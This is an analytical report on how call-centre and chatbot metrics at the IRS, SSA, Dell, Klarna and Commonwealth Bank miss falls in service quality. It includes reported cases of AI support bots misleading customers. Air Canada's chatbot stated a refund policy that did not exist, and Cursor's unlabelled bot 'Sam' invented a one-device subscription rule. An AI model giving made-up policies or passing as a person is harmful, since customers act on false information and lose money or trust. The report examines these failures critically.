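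But the IRS had also set a target of 85% for it, and the employees who answer the main lines also process taxpayers' letters. To meet the target in busy hours, the agency had to put more people on the phones than it needed in quiet hours. These employees spent 1.27 million hours waiting for calls in the 2023 filing season, 34% of their time on the phones, and 1.1 million hours in the 2024 season. By the end of the 2024 season, 66% of the 6.8 million letters and cases waiting for them were overdue, up from 61% a year earlier. People who get no reply to a letter often call to ask about it, so the effort to answer more calls probably also caused some of them.

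### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 filing season is the clearest example of the level-of-service figure failing to show a change. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* (2025) gives 87% for the main lines, almost the same as the year before. The table also includes the totals for all lines and the 2026 figures from the National Taxpayer Advocate (2026).

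| Filing season | Calls received | Answered by staff | Share answered by staff | Level of service, main lines | Average hold, all lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39.9 million | 12.4 million | 31% | 88% | 8 minutes |
| 2025 | 50.2 million | 12.4 million | 25% | 87% | 8 minutes |
| 2026 | 48.1 million | 9.9 million | 21% | 73% | 14 minutes |

The IRS received ten million more calls in 2025 than in 2024, and its staff answered no more calls than before, yet the published level of service fell by only one point. Some of the additional callers may have gotten what they needed from automation, and others may have given up. A manager who looked only at the level of service would have seen no reason to investigate.

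In 2026 the figure did fall, by 14 points, but the fall is also hard to interpret, because the IRS had lowered its target to 70% and one part of its service got better that year. In *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?*, an article for the Tax Policy Center, Johnson and Holtzblatt link the lower target to a staff shortage, since the agency had made only two-thirds of the hires it needed for 85%. The National Taxpayer Advocate had recommended a lower target for a different reason, to free employees to answer letters, and reported in June 2026 that many people whose letters and account problems might have sat unresolved had benefited.

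The callers who had the most trouble in 2026 were again largely outside the main group. Staff answered 31% of calls to the payment-plan line, after an average hold of 45 minutes, and 19% of calls to the identity-check line, which taxpayers must use to release a refund the IRS has held on suspicion of identity theft.

In January 2026 the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, announced that the agency would replace its "level of service" measure with measures of how fast it answers calls, the share of callers who hang up, and time on the line. Johnson and Holtzblatt noted that he had not explained how the agency would count people the system sends to automation, or whether "time on line" included chatbots. They also asked for past results under the new definitions, for comparison.

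The IRS describes two further measures in its written replies to the National Taxpayer Advocate, which appear in the advocate's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. The first, the Assistor Service Rate, came into use on 26 January 2026, and the agency describes it as the level of service plus live chats with staff. If it keeps the old formula for calls, it still excludes those sent to automation.

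The IRS scheduled the second measure, the Customer Response Rate, for 1 October 2026, subject to its leaders' approval. This measure adds letters and other paper cases. The agency would divide the number of calls and chats answered and cases closed by the number received, and it calls the result the percentage of inquiries resolved. Including paper is an improvement because moving employees from letters to phones would no longer automatically raise the score. But an answered call would count as resolved even if the answer was wrong. The advocate raised much the same objection and asked the agency to factor in whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved.

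### Behind the answered calls and chats

Two TIGTA audits from June 2026 examined what happened after taxpayers got through. For the first, *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026), auditors listened to 200 calls that the IRS had recorded on five lines between February and May 2025. Most taxpayers received courteous and accurate service, but in 52 of the calls, or 26%, the service was poor. Some of these calls had more than one fault:

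- In 22, the call dropped, the employee ended it too early, or a promised transfer never happened.
- In 20, the employee put the taxpayer on hold for too long, in some cases for more than half an hour.
- In 14, the taxpayer received inaccurate information.
- In seven, the employee was rude, used jargon or had a noisy background.

The level of service counts a call as answered once an employee picks up, so none of these faults would lower it. From the sample, TIGTA estimated that about a million taxpayers received poor service on the lines it examined. It put the rate of poor service at 34% for the three lines from the main group and 18% for the two compliance lines. The sample is too small to be sure that the IRS served callers worst where its published figure was highest, because the first rate could be anywhere from 21% to 48% and the second from 8% to 37%.

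Employees handled all of these calls, so automation did not cause the faults. But the faults do show that reaching a person is a weak test of service. The IRS's internal reviewers had reported similar problems, including bad transfers and rudeness, in annual reports going back to 2020. The agency responded to individual errors with tutorials and other training, but the same faults kept appearing. The IRS does not systematically track why calls end early. It told the advocate that its technology can't reliably determine whether the taxpayer, the employee or a technical problem ended a conversation, and that finding out would mean reviewing a large number of recordings.

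The second audit, TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), covers the IRS department that deals with unpaid taxes. The department began a trial of live chat with staff in 2017 and added a chatbot with prewritten answers in 2021. The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether the chat services worked or how they affected the number of phone calls. By then the agency had claimed in its documents that the chat services saved people time and reduced demand on the phones. TIGTA concluded that the IRS could not support either claim.

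At the end of each live chat, the IRS employee was supposed to choose one of three codes. One of them, "resolved or deflected", covered both taxpayers whose question had been answered and taxpayers who had been sent to another part of the IRS. The other two were for chats that disconnected and for taxpayers told to phone the department instead. For most of 2023 and all of 2024, the reports showed 635,684 outcomes, of which 46% were "resolved or deflected". That total includes 136,838 people who left before an employee joined the chat. The IRS excludes them when it assesses performance, which raises the share to 58%. Nobody can tell from either figure how many of the "resolved" chats were referrals.

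The reports also showed 22,628 more outcomes than chats, because some employees had chosen several outcome codes for one chat. Others had chosen none. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the software allowed no more than three. The agency's technicians suspected that employees were leaving finished chats open, which distorted the calculated length of each chat. They and the vendor were still looking for the cause in December 2025.

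Managers had noticed that outcomes and chats didn't match but had not looked into why, even though the figures were impossible. The figures also hid the fact that some employees really were handling several chats at once. The auditors read the transcripts of 40 employees whose records suggested overlapping chats and found that 24 had done this. Twelve of the 24 had done so when one of the taxpayers had passed an identity check, which creates a risk of sending one person's tax details to another.

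The auditors also tested the chatbot directly, which required no performance data. They typed in 53 terms, and the chatbot failed to recognise 44 of them or answered them inadequately. In some cases it replied with computer code. Its menus worked better, with problems in 29 of the 206 paths the auditors followed.

At the end of a session, the chatbot asked users two questions about whether its information had helped and told them the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service. When TIGTA asked for the results, IRS officials said they did not collect or review the answers. Yet the IRS told the National Taxpayer Advocate that it already collects survey data on its chatbots and phone bots. Both statements could be true if they concern different chatbots. The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had already fixed the broken links and poor answers.

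### Social Security's seven-minute wait

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits to tens of millions of Americans, moved its national phone line to a new system in August 2024. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the agency's published waiting times the following summer, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General audited them at her request. Its report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), covers the year to September 2025.

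The SSA's phone system offers to call people back if their expected wait is more than five minutes. The agency's average speed of answer counts everyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes. If one caller holds for 21 minutes and two others accept the first offer and are called back an hour later, the reported average is seven minutes, even though all three waited at least 21.

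The agency also tracked the two kinds of wait separately, as shown in the table.

| Average wait | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure, with callbacks as zero | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Callers who stayed on the line | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Callers waiting for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |

Callbacks made up 23.8 million of the roughly 33 million calls staff handled over the year, so counting their waits as zero had a large effect on the average. A rough calculation from the September figures suggests that about 37% of callers held and the rest took a callback. The average time to reach a person was about 46 minutes when both kinds of wait are counted in full.

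Replacing the seven minutes with that number would be unfair, because people waiting for a callback can do other things, and many would choose an hour of that over 19 minutes on hold. The separate figures are more useful than either average. The agency added both to its website in March 2025, but in July it removed most of its phone measures, including the callback wait, and kept the average speed of answer. It had five commissioners or acting commissioners during the year, and its experts told the auditors that the choice of measures reflected what each leadership thought mattered most to the public.

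The auditors recalculated the SSA's published monthly figures and concluded that they were accurate and that service had improved. The table also shows improvement, with all three waits falling by more than 40% between October and September. The auditors credited the new phone system and a change in staffing. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the national line, and the published wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5. SSA managers reported no major problems at the local offices as a result, but the auditors did not check this, so some of the waiting may have moved from the phones to the offices.

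None of the three waits includes people who never got through. About 25 million calls ended without service during the year. In September, callers who gave up in the queue had waited an average of 22 minutes. If staff did not return a call by the end of the day, the system cancelled the callback and the person had to call again. The SSA counted these calls as abandoned, even though the agency had failed to call back.

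The largest change was in automation. The new system includes a chatbot that can answer 74 common questions aloud. Automated services handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 fiscal year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. The SSA reported serving 68 million callers in 2025, 65% more than the year before. Subtracting the automated calls leaves about 33 million callers served by staff, down from roughly 37 million, so automation accounts for the whole increase.

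Part of the increase may come from a counting error. For some months the agency counted each automated response as a call, so somebody who asked two questions counted twice. It corrected this in April 2025. From May to September it still served about 5.1 million callers a month, compared with an average of about 3.4 million in the previous year, so most of the growth seems to be real, though the auditors did not verify the 2024 figures.

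It is much less certain whether automation served these people well. The SSA counted callers as abandoning the automated system only if they hung up without giving a response or completing a task. Someone who asked a question, got an unhelpful answer and hung up could therefore count as served, much as they could under the containment rate.

People could take a survey after a call with an SSA employee, and 87% of those who responded said that the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation got no such survey, so the 87% excludes the 35 million calls that automation handled alone that year, which was more than staff handled. Those callers could leave feedback on the agency's website, and the SSA told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls, which could reveal many wrong answers.

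## What happened to service when call centres moved offshore, and who noticed?

Phone menus and websites were one way to spend less on service staff. From the late 1990s, many firms also cut this spending by hiring people to answer phones in countries where wages were lower. *How Does Customer Service Offshoring Impact Customer Satisfaction?* (Whitaker, Krishnan and colleagues, 2019) cites research showing that staff account for about 65% of the cost of running a service centre, and that a firm could save 25–30% of the total by handing the work to contractors or moving it abroad. If all of that saving came from pay, the wage bill would fall by roughly two-fifths. Computers had made the move practical by letting firms break service work into standard steps that somebody far away could follow. Some firms also wanted skilled workers or new markets, according to the University of Michigan's *Offshoring*.

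Offshoring means moving work abroad, and outsourcing means paying another company to do it. A firm can do either without the other. An American computer maker, for example, might run its own centre in Bangalore or hire a contractor in Ohio. Most early research on customers' reactions did not separate the two, so it could not show which one customers disliked.

### A small loss across 150 firms

Whitaker and colleagues separated offshoring from outsourcing, using data on 150 North American firms and business units from 1998 to 2006. They measured satisfaction with the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which at the time scored each firm from 0 to 100 based on yearly phone interviews with about 250 of its customers. Offshoring was harder to measure, because US firms do not have to report it. One of the researchers went through 60,000 to 70,000 news articles and recorded, for each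 year, whether a firm used a contractor abroad, a contractor at home or its own centre abroad. This produced 1,145 yearly observations.

The table shows how satisfaction differed under each arrangement, after allowing for the firm's size, its industry and the general rise in scores over the period. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Who answered customers | Firms that did this | Difference in satisfaction | 95% range |
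|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor abroad | 32 | −1.25 points | −2.0 to −0.5 |
| Contractor at home | 51 | −0.62 points | −1.4 to +0.1 |
| Firm's own centre abroad | 4 | +0.09 points | −1.7 to +1.9 |

Customers were less satisfied with firms that used a contractor abroad. The evidence on contractors at home is weaker because the range of estimates includes zero. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that outsourcing, rather than distance, may be the problem, because a contractor's staff may know less about the firm's products. An earlier study they cite supports this, as customers in it were more satisfied with how staff solved problems at a firm's own offshore centre than at a contractor's.

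The explanation is plausible, but the data on the 150 firms cannot show whether it is right. Only four of the firms had their own centres abroad, and the range for those four is wide enough to include a fall as large as the one for contractors abroad. The ranges for contractors abroad and at home also overlap, so contractors abroad may be no worse than those at home.

The researchers also looked at manufacturers and service firms separately. Manufacturers that used a contractor abroad scored 1.66 points lower and service firms that did so scored 0.60 points lower, but only the result for manufacturers was statistically significant. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that people phone a manufacturer when something has broken and are impatient with delay, whereas a call to a bank is often the service itself. But the range for service firms runs from −1.7 to +0.5, so they may have lost as much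 as the manufacturers did. Manufacturers with their own centres abroad also scored 1.48 points lower on customers' ratings of product quality, which counts against the idea that owning the centre protects a firm.

The news articles are an imperfect record of which firms sent calls offshore. When India's software and services trade association checked which of the firms were sending work to India in 2005, its records agreed with the articles 80% of the time. Random mistakes of this kind tend to make a real difference look smaller. The coding was also yes or no, so a firm that sent 5% of its calls abroad counted the same as one that sent nearly all of them.

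A more serious problem is that firms chose whether to outsource. A firm under pressure to cut costs may hire a contractor and cheapen its products in the same year, and satisfaction would fall for both reasons. The estimates also vary with the period studied. For domestic contractors, the difference is −0.62 over all nine years, but −2.4 in the first five and −1.3 in the last four. The nine-year estimate is smaller than the estimate for either part, so it probably depends heavily on which firms the model compares. The study is good evidence that customers were slightly less satisfied when service was outsourced, but not that outsourcing caused the whole difference.

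### Why one firm could miss it

Even if a firm did lose 1.25 points by moving its phone lines, it would have had trouble seeing the loss in its yearly ACSI score. If individual customers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone could move the average of 250 interviews by about 2.5 points in either direction, and the change from one year to the next by about 3.5. The firm would need about 2,000 interviews a year to reduce that 3.5-point margin to 1.25, and about 4,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Whitaker and colleagues could find so small a difference because they combined scores from some 286,000 interviews.

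The ACSI is also poorly suited to detecting worse phone service, because it measures satisfaction with everything the firm sells, and many of the people interviewed will not have phoned for help that year. If one customer in ten phones, and only those customers notice the change, a fall of 1.25 points in the overall score means a fall of 12.5 points among callers. A survey of 250 callers before the move and 250 after would easily detect a fall that large, but few managers commission research on a service that seems to be working.

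M. S. Krishnan, who co-wrote the study, said in the University of Michigan's account that when firms first decide to outsource, they may take a short-term view based on how their internal processes perform. Cost per call and call length are two measures of that performance.

### Callers who thought they had reached another country

CFI Group, a firm that sells satisfaction research, did survey callers. Its *Contact Center Satisfaction Index 2010* (Teodoru, 2010) covers 1,593 people who had phoned a company and spoken to its staff in the previous month. Those who thought the centre was in the United States gave it an average score of 79 out of 100, and those who thought it was abroad gave it 58. The gap had been 26 points in 2007, according to CFI Group's *Issue Resolution and Offshoring Have Major Impact on Customer Satisfaction* (2007). These findings are not fully independent of the 150-firm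 study, because Claes Fornell, who co-wrote that study, founded CFI Group and headed the ACSI.

The gap of 21 points is much larger than the difference of 1.25 partly because CFI Group asked only callers, and only about the call. The 58 also comes from few people. In CFI Group's *Survey* (2010), 9% of respondents said their latest call had gone to an offshore agent, which would be about 140 people.

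The larger problem is that the callers were guessing where the centre was. destinationCRM's *Quality Care May Not Be Enough for Offshore Contact Centers* describes two surveys from 2005 with the same weakness. J. B. Wood, whose trade association ran one of them, admitted that many people who said they had never spoken to an offshore agent probably had without realising it. A caller has little reason to wonder where the agent is when the conversation goes smoothly, so good offshore calls are counted in the average for American centres.

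This could produce a large gap even if the two kinds of centre were equally good. Suppose each centre handles 1,000 calls, and callers rate 800 of them at 80 and the other 200 at 40, so both centres average 72. Suppose also that callers to the offshore centre recognise that it is offshore in all 200 of the bad calls but in only 200 of the good ones. The calls that people believe went abroad then average 60 and all the others average 75, a 15-point gap caused entirely by mistaken guesses.

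Some callers also dislike offshore service even when it is good. In Wood's survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 opposed US companies using overseas centres, compared with 34% of those aged 18 to 25, and the age gap persisted among people who thought the service had been good. destinationCRM's *The Debate Over Offshore Service Continues* reports that in the other survey, 65% said they would probably reduce or end their dealings with a company that moved its service overseas, and 48% gave nationalism as their reason. But what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do. Whitaker and colleagues cite a survey in which 81% of customers disapproved of offshore service but only 16% were boycotting a firm because of it.

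The mix of calls probably affected scores too. If firms sent a larger share of their technical support calls abroad than of their simple billing questions, offshore staff would have had harder calls and lower scores. In CFI Group's 2007 survey, computer makers' call centres scored lowest of the six industries, at 64, and nearly a quarter of their callers hung up with the problem unsolved.

Still, the CFI surveys contain signs of a real loss. In 2010, 94% of callers who thought they had reached a US centre said it had solved their problem, and 67% said it had done so on the first call. For centres that callers thought were abroad, the shares were 85% and 50%. Satisfaction scores averaged 85 among people whose problem took one call, 60 among those who needed three or more, and 36 among those still waiting for a solution. Applying these scores to the two groups produces a gap of five or six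 points, so the reported difference in solved problems explains about a quarter of the 21-point gap in satisfaction.

Language explains some of the rest. Callers had trouble understanding offshore agents, and having to ask for every instruction twice takes more effort, even if the instructions are right. They still rated offshore agents almost as highly as US agents for courtesy and empathy. Prejudice may have made some callers less patient with an accent, but it would probably have lowered the courtesy scores too.

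CFI Group also reported that the share of callers who said they had reached an offshore agent fell from 15% in 2008 to 9% in 2010, and suggested that companies were getting the message. That may be right, but the share would also have fallen if offshore agents had become harder to recognise.

### Dell's business customers and its home users

Dell opened a support centre in Bangalore in April 2001. By November 2003 it had more than 2,000 support staff there and in Hyderabad, according to Rediff's *Dell denies moving Bangalore jobs to US* (2003). That month Dell began sending calls about its Optiplex desktops and Latitude laptops, sold mostly to businesses, back to centres in Texas, Idaho and Tennessee. Business customers had told Dell they did not like the support, a spokesman said in Computerworld's *Dell shifts some support calls to US after complaints*. Some had complained of strong accents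 and scripted answers, according to the Associated Press report in News On 6's *Amid complaints, Dell will stop using Indian tech support for corporate customers* (2003).

Dell kept sending home users' calls to whichever of its 20 centres around the world had capacity, including the one in Bangalore. E-Commerce Times noted at the time that Dell's own online forum was full of recent complaints about attempts to get support.

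The most obvious reason Dell's business customers got their way is that they spent more. Individual consumers made up only 15% of Dell's business, according to The New York Times' *Falling Short of A+* (2006), and a company that buys thousands of computers can threaten to buy the next batch elsewhere, so its complaints carry more weight than a household's. Business customers may also have gotten their way because more of them complained, but Dell did not publish how often each group did.

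Dell's public statements did little to clarify what had happened. Network Computing reported that the company called the move a "small process change" and declined to give a reason. The next day Dell's Indian subsidiary denied that it was shifting any business support to the United States. A researcher recording offshoring from news reports would have had to decide which statement to believe.

For home users the return took about two more years. In November 2004 Dell's chief executive, Kevin Rollins, told CNET News that service scores had "hit the trough" and were rising, and that he thought the problem was under control (quoted in Bott, *Memo to Dell CEO Kevin Rollins*, 2004). Nine months later Dell's ACSI score fell from 79 to 74, more than the 3.5 points that chance could produce under the earlier assumption. Before that, the score had hardly moved from its 2000 level of 80, according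 to eWeek's *Dells Customer Satisfaction Drops, Survey Shows* (2005), even though business customers were complaining, as one would expect from an index that covers household consumers. ACSI (2005) said that customer service in particular had become a problem and that Dell's lagged behind the rest of the industry.

Dell's internal score for how likely customers were to buy again also fell, giving the company its own warning. But *Dell in the penalty box* (Kirkpatrick, 2006) reports that managers judged call-centre staff mainly on the length of each call, and that customers with unsolved problems phoned again, angrier than before. Michael Dell, the company's founder, admitted that the team had been "managing cost instead of managing service and quality".

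Richard Hunter, whom Rollins had put in charge of customer service, told BusinessWeek in 2006 that Dell was transferring close to 45% of the half a million calls it received from consumers each week, or about 225,000 (the interview is reprinted in Crossing Wall Street's *Dell Focuses on Customer Service*). Dell had set up separate queues for separate products, so a laptop owner could easily reach a desktop technician. Transferring a caller is also a quick way to end a call, and staff judged on call length had little reason to avoid it. Later that year, Dell's *The Telephone System… Getting It Right* reported about 15,000 fewer transfers a week than three months earlier, which would be a reduction of about 7%. Dell's executives had also begun listening to calls every week.

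Rollins gave a simpler account in eWeek's *Dell CEO*, saying that Dell had put too few resources into supporting American consumers and that this was "just a function of missing it". He added that support for businesses was still fine. As complaints mounted, he ordered a reversal. Dell staffed new call centres in North America, hired thousands of people, mostly there, and began to measure how well staff solved problems on the first call. The company put the cost of its changes at $150 million.

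Dell told Kirkpatrick that it had received two million fewer support calls in a quarter than expected, and that average hold time had halved. Its ACSI score rose to 78 in 2006, according to InformationWeek's *Computer makers reach 12 year high in customer satisfaction*. But Dell had also cut its use of temporary workers and stopped telling customers with Microsoft Office problems to call Microsoft, so bringing calls home was only one of several possible causes of these improvements. Computerworld's *Dell customer satisfaction levels slip again* reported that the score fell by four or five points in 2007. Both changes in the score are only slightly larger than chance could produce, so the recovery may have been smaller than it looked in 2006.

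Dell still had difficulty seeing service from the customer's side. Its resolution rate counted a technical support call as a success unless the customer contacted the company again within seven days, according to Sen's 2009 thesis, *Identifying System-Wide Contact Center Cost Reduction Opportunities Through Lean, Customer-Focused IT Metrics*, written with Dell's cooperation. The company had no data set that followed each customer from first contact to last, and Sen built one from activity records already in Dell's data warehouse.

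## How was quality loss noticed at firms that replaced service staff with AI?

Dell's business customers spent enough to make the company listen. At firms that have since replaced service staff with AI, the first public sign of trouble has come from a chief executive, a trade union or individual customers.

### Klarna's launch figures

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later lender, launched an AI customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's service chats, and Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, customers rated the assistant as highly as they rated staff, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to the year's profit. Shares in Teleperformance,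 which runs call centres for other companies, fell sharply on the news, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

The figure for repeat inquiries is the most informative number in the announcement, and few firms publish one. But it covered only one month, which is too short to include customers who discovered a mistake later.

The satisfaction figure is harder to interpret because the assistant took many of the easy questions. Suppose staff averaged 4.6 out of 5 on easy questions and 4.0 on hard ones, and handled two easy questions for every hard one. Their overall average was then 4.4. If the assistant takes over the easy questions and also scores 4.4, it matches the staff's overall average, but customers with easy questions are less satisfied than before. Klarna didn't say in its announcement whether it had compared similar questions.

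The company's own numbers suggest that the questions were easy. If a full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, 700 of them would have less than three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Staff may have handled several chats at once, and the earlier 11 minutes may have included waiting, but three minutes is too short to sort out a disputed charge. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited help documents and quickly passed him to a person. He called it a filter but praised it for not making things up.

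It is also unclear how much the assistant saved. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $240 million in 2023 to $203 million in 2024, close to the promised $40 million. But Fintech Takes points out that spending had already fallen from $287 million in 2022, before the assistant launched. That earlier drop of $47 million was larger than the $37 million drop in the assistant's first year.

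### What "lower quality" referred to

In May 2025, about 14 months after the launch figures, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna had begun recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. In his quoted remarks, Siemiatkowski did not name any measure that had fallen.

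Klarna's published measures had not fallen. In its quarterly report later that month, Klarna said satisfaction had remained steady since the assistant's launch and the cost of customer service had dropped from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction in two years. The table compares the launch figures with those Klarna gave in May 2025, as reported by CX Dive, a trade publication, and by March (2025) in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

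| Measure | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Handled by the assistant | Two-thirds of chats | Two-thirds of inquiries |
| Customer satisfaction | On par with staff | Steady since launch |
| Repeat inquiries | 25% fewer | 25% fewer |
| Time to resolve | Under 2 minutes, down from 11 | Under 2 minutes, 82% better |
| Equivalent full-time staff | 700 | 800 |

Going from 11 minutes to two is an 82% improvement, so the second column may largely repeat the first month's results. Performance may also have stayed constant for more than a year. But if Klarna did not measure again, its figures for speed and repeat inquiries could not have shown a later decline.

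The evidence suggests that the assistant kept its share of the work and Klarna added some people, though much of the press coverage treated the May interview as a retreat from AI. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents, of whom it had two so far. Klarna eventually planned for these freelancers to replace "the few thousand human agents" that it paid contractors to provide, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

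If "a few thousand" contractors' staff means about 3,000 people, the assistant was handling two-thirds of inquiries but doing only about a fifth of the work. The staff may also have had other duties, but people evidently still did most of the work of serving Klarna's customers.

Siemiatkowski may have been referring to the contractors when he spoke of "lower quality". Straight after using the phrase, he said that the way forward was to invest in "the quality of the human support". March reports that he also criticised the customer service industry's reliance on outsourced agents who knew little about the product and followed rigid templates. Whitaker and colleagues suspected something similar about contractors in their study of offshoring. If this is what he meant, the AI assistant's figures could all have been accurate and still have missed the problem, because they didn't cover the contractors'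 work.

A third possibility is that the assistant served some customers badly. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive in November 2025 that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions. The article gives no count of these complaints. The complaints fit Siemiatkowski's own statement that AI often handles basic tasks more efficiently, while customers with complex problems tend to be more satisfied with a skilled person. A minority with hard problems could have received worse service without average satisfaction changing much.

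These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. In September 2025, the week Klarna listed its shares in New York, Siemiatkowski said that the company had "over indexed" and had been correcting course for six months. That would mean the correction began about two months before the Bloomberg interview. But Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) connects his remark with cost-cutting across the company, including marketing and software, so the remark is weak evidence about the help desk.

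### Klarna's case for lasting gains

Klarna is the most famous example of a firm changing course, but it says that its gains have lasted. In November 2025 it reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, had saved $60 million and still matched human agents on customer satisfaction. Its spending on service and operations rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later, but the number of active users grew by 32% over the same period, so spending per user fell by about 10%.

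The evidence that service became cheaper is fairly good, since costs appear in Klarna's accounts, but the evidence that quality held up is weaker. Klarna chose which service figures to publish, and it was preparing to sell shares for much of the period. Siemiatkowski cited a net promoter score of 73, but that score covers the whole company, not just its help desk.

Klarna collects information that could reveal a loss of quality. It says in its *Annual Report 2025* that it surveys customers after phone and chat contacts, asking whether it resolved their issue and how satisfied they were. It also classifies each complaint by its main cause and checks every month for unexpected increases. The company says it has not yet set time-bound targets for its effects on consumers, so it has no published standard that a bad result would breach.

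In a podcast interview in early 2026, Siemiatkowski described AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as a "VIP experience". He repeated that there had been too much focus on cost. CX Foundation (2026) found this somewhat surprising because Klarna had boasted in a 2024 press release, since deleted, that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents. According to CX Dive, Klarna was recruiting service agents from among its own customers. Siemiatkowski said satisfaction with them was "through the roof" but gave no figure. He also said nobody had lost a job to the assistant, because the contractors had moved their staff to other clients.

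Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active users for the third quarter of 2026, 7% more than a year earlier, and 12% more revenue. Bad service was therefore probably not driving customers away in large numbers. But these figures are weak evidence of how well Klarna served the customers who asked for help, because a customer whose payments go through normally can use Klarna for years without contacting it.

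### Commonwealth Bank and the calls that did not fall

At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, the mistake became apparent within a month. In late July 2025 the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles after installing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports that these were half of the 90 roles the bank planned to cut.

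The bank justified the job cuts by citing a reduction of 2,000 calls a week. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank said the bot had achieved this reduction, whereas The Market Online's *'Not redundant': CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that the bank expected it. If the second report is right, the bank cut jobs based on a forecast.

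Staff could compare the bank's claim with what they saw at work. The Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but the bank could check this union's account against roster and overtime records. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

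On 21 August, after a three-week review and four days before the union's next scheduled hearing, the bank announced that it would keep the roles. It said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Crozier (2025) in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), a summary of Australian Financial Review reporting. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank had apologised to the staff and offered them a choice between staying and voluntary redundancy.

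The bank might have looked again if it had compared the weekly reduction of 2,000 calls with the hours its staff worked. Forty-five people working a 38-hour week provide 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of those calls. Even if they spent only two-thirds of their time on calls, each call would have to last more than half an hour. Unless the calls were unusually long, the reduction would have freed far fewer than 45 people. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but the call figure alone could not justify them.

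The bot may still have worked. Suppose a bank's staff answer 50,000 calls a week. A bot takes over 2,000 of those calls in the same month that a rise in interest rates brings in 5,000 more a week. Staff now have 53,000 calls to answer, but would have had 55,000 without the bot, so the two sides could both be telling the truth. To measure the bot's effect, the bank would have needed to know how many calls would have reached staff without it, for example by sending a random share of callers straight to staff.

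The dispute exposed a staffing error, but it does not prove that service got worse. Callers may have waited longer while managers scrambled to arrange overtime, and some of the extra calls may have come from people the bot had failed to help the first time. But calls can also increase just because more people have questions. The reversal probably came before customers felt most of the effects of losing 45 people, so the outcome was better than in the other cases, but there is less evidence about quality.

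### Errors that single customers exposed

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the difference.

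Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024, 15 months after the conversation, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Ivanova writes that the airline had to give back $880, but that was the amount Moffatt had claimed.

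Air Canada learned of its chatbot's error a year before the ruling made it famous. It found out because the wrong answer was in the customer's favour, so Moffatt applied for money and was refused. A customer wrongly told that no discount existed would have paid the full fare and had nothing to apply for. Errors that cost the customer money are therefore harder to discover than errors that promise too much, even when they are equally common.

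Cursor, an AI coding tool, had a similar problem in April 2025, and it became public within hours. Some users found that the software logged them out when they switched computers. One emailed the company and received a reply, signed "Sam", saying that a subscription covered only one device. Sam was an AI bot, and no such rule existed. The user posted about it on Reddit, and other customers, many of whom worked on several computers, began announcing that they were cancelling. The company then replied that the bot had been wrong. Its co-founder Michael Truell apologised, said that the user had received a refund, and promised to label AI replies to support emails.

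News of the error spread quickly because the invented rule would have applied to everyone and Cursor's customers talk to one another online. If Sam had invented a reason for one person's unexpected charge, nobody else could have recognised the mistake. The usual figures would probably not have revealed the invented rule either. If a firm treats silence as success, it counts a customer who believes such a rule and cancels without replying as a resolved contact.

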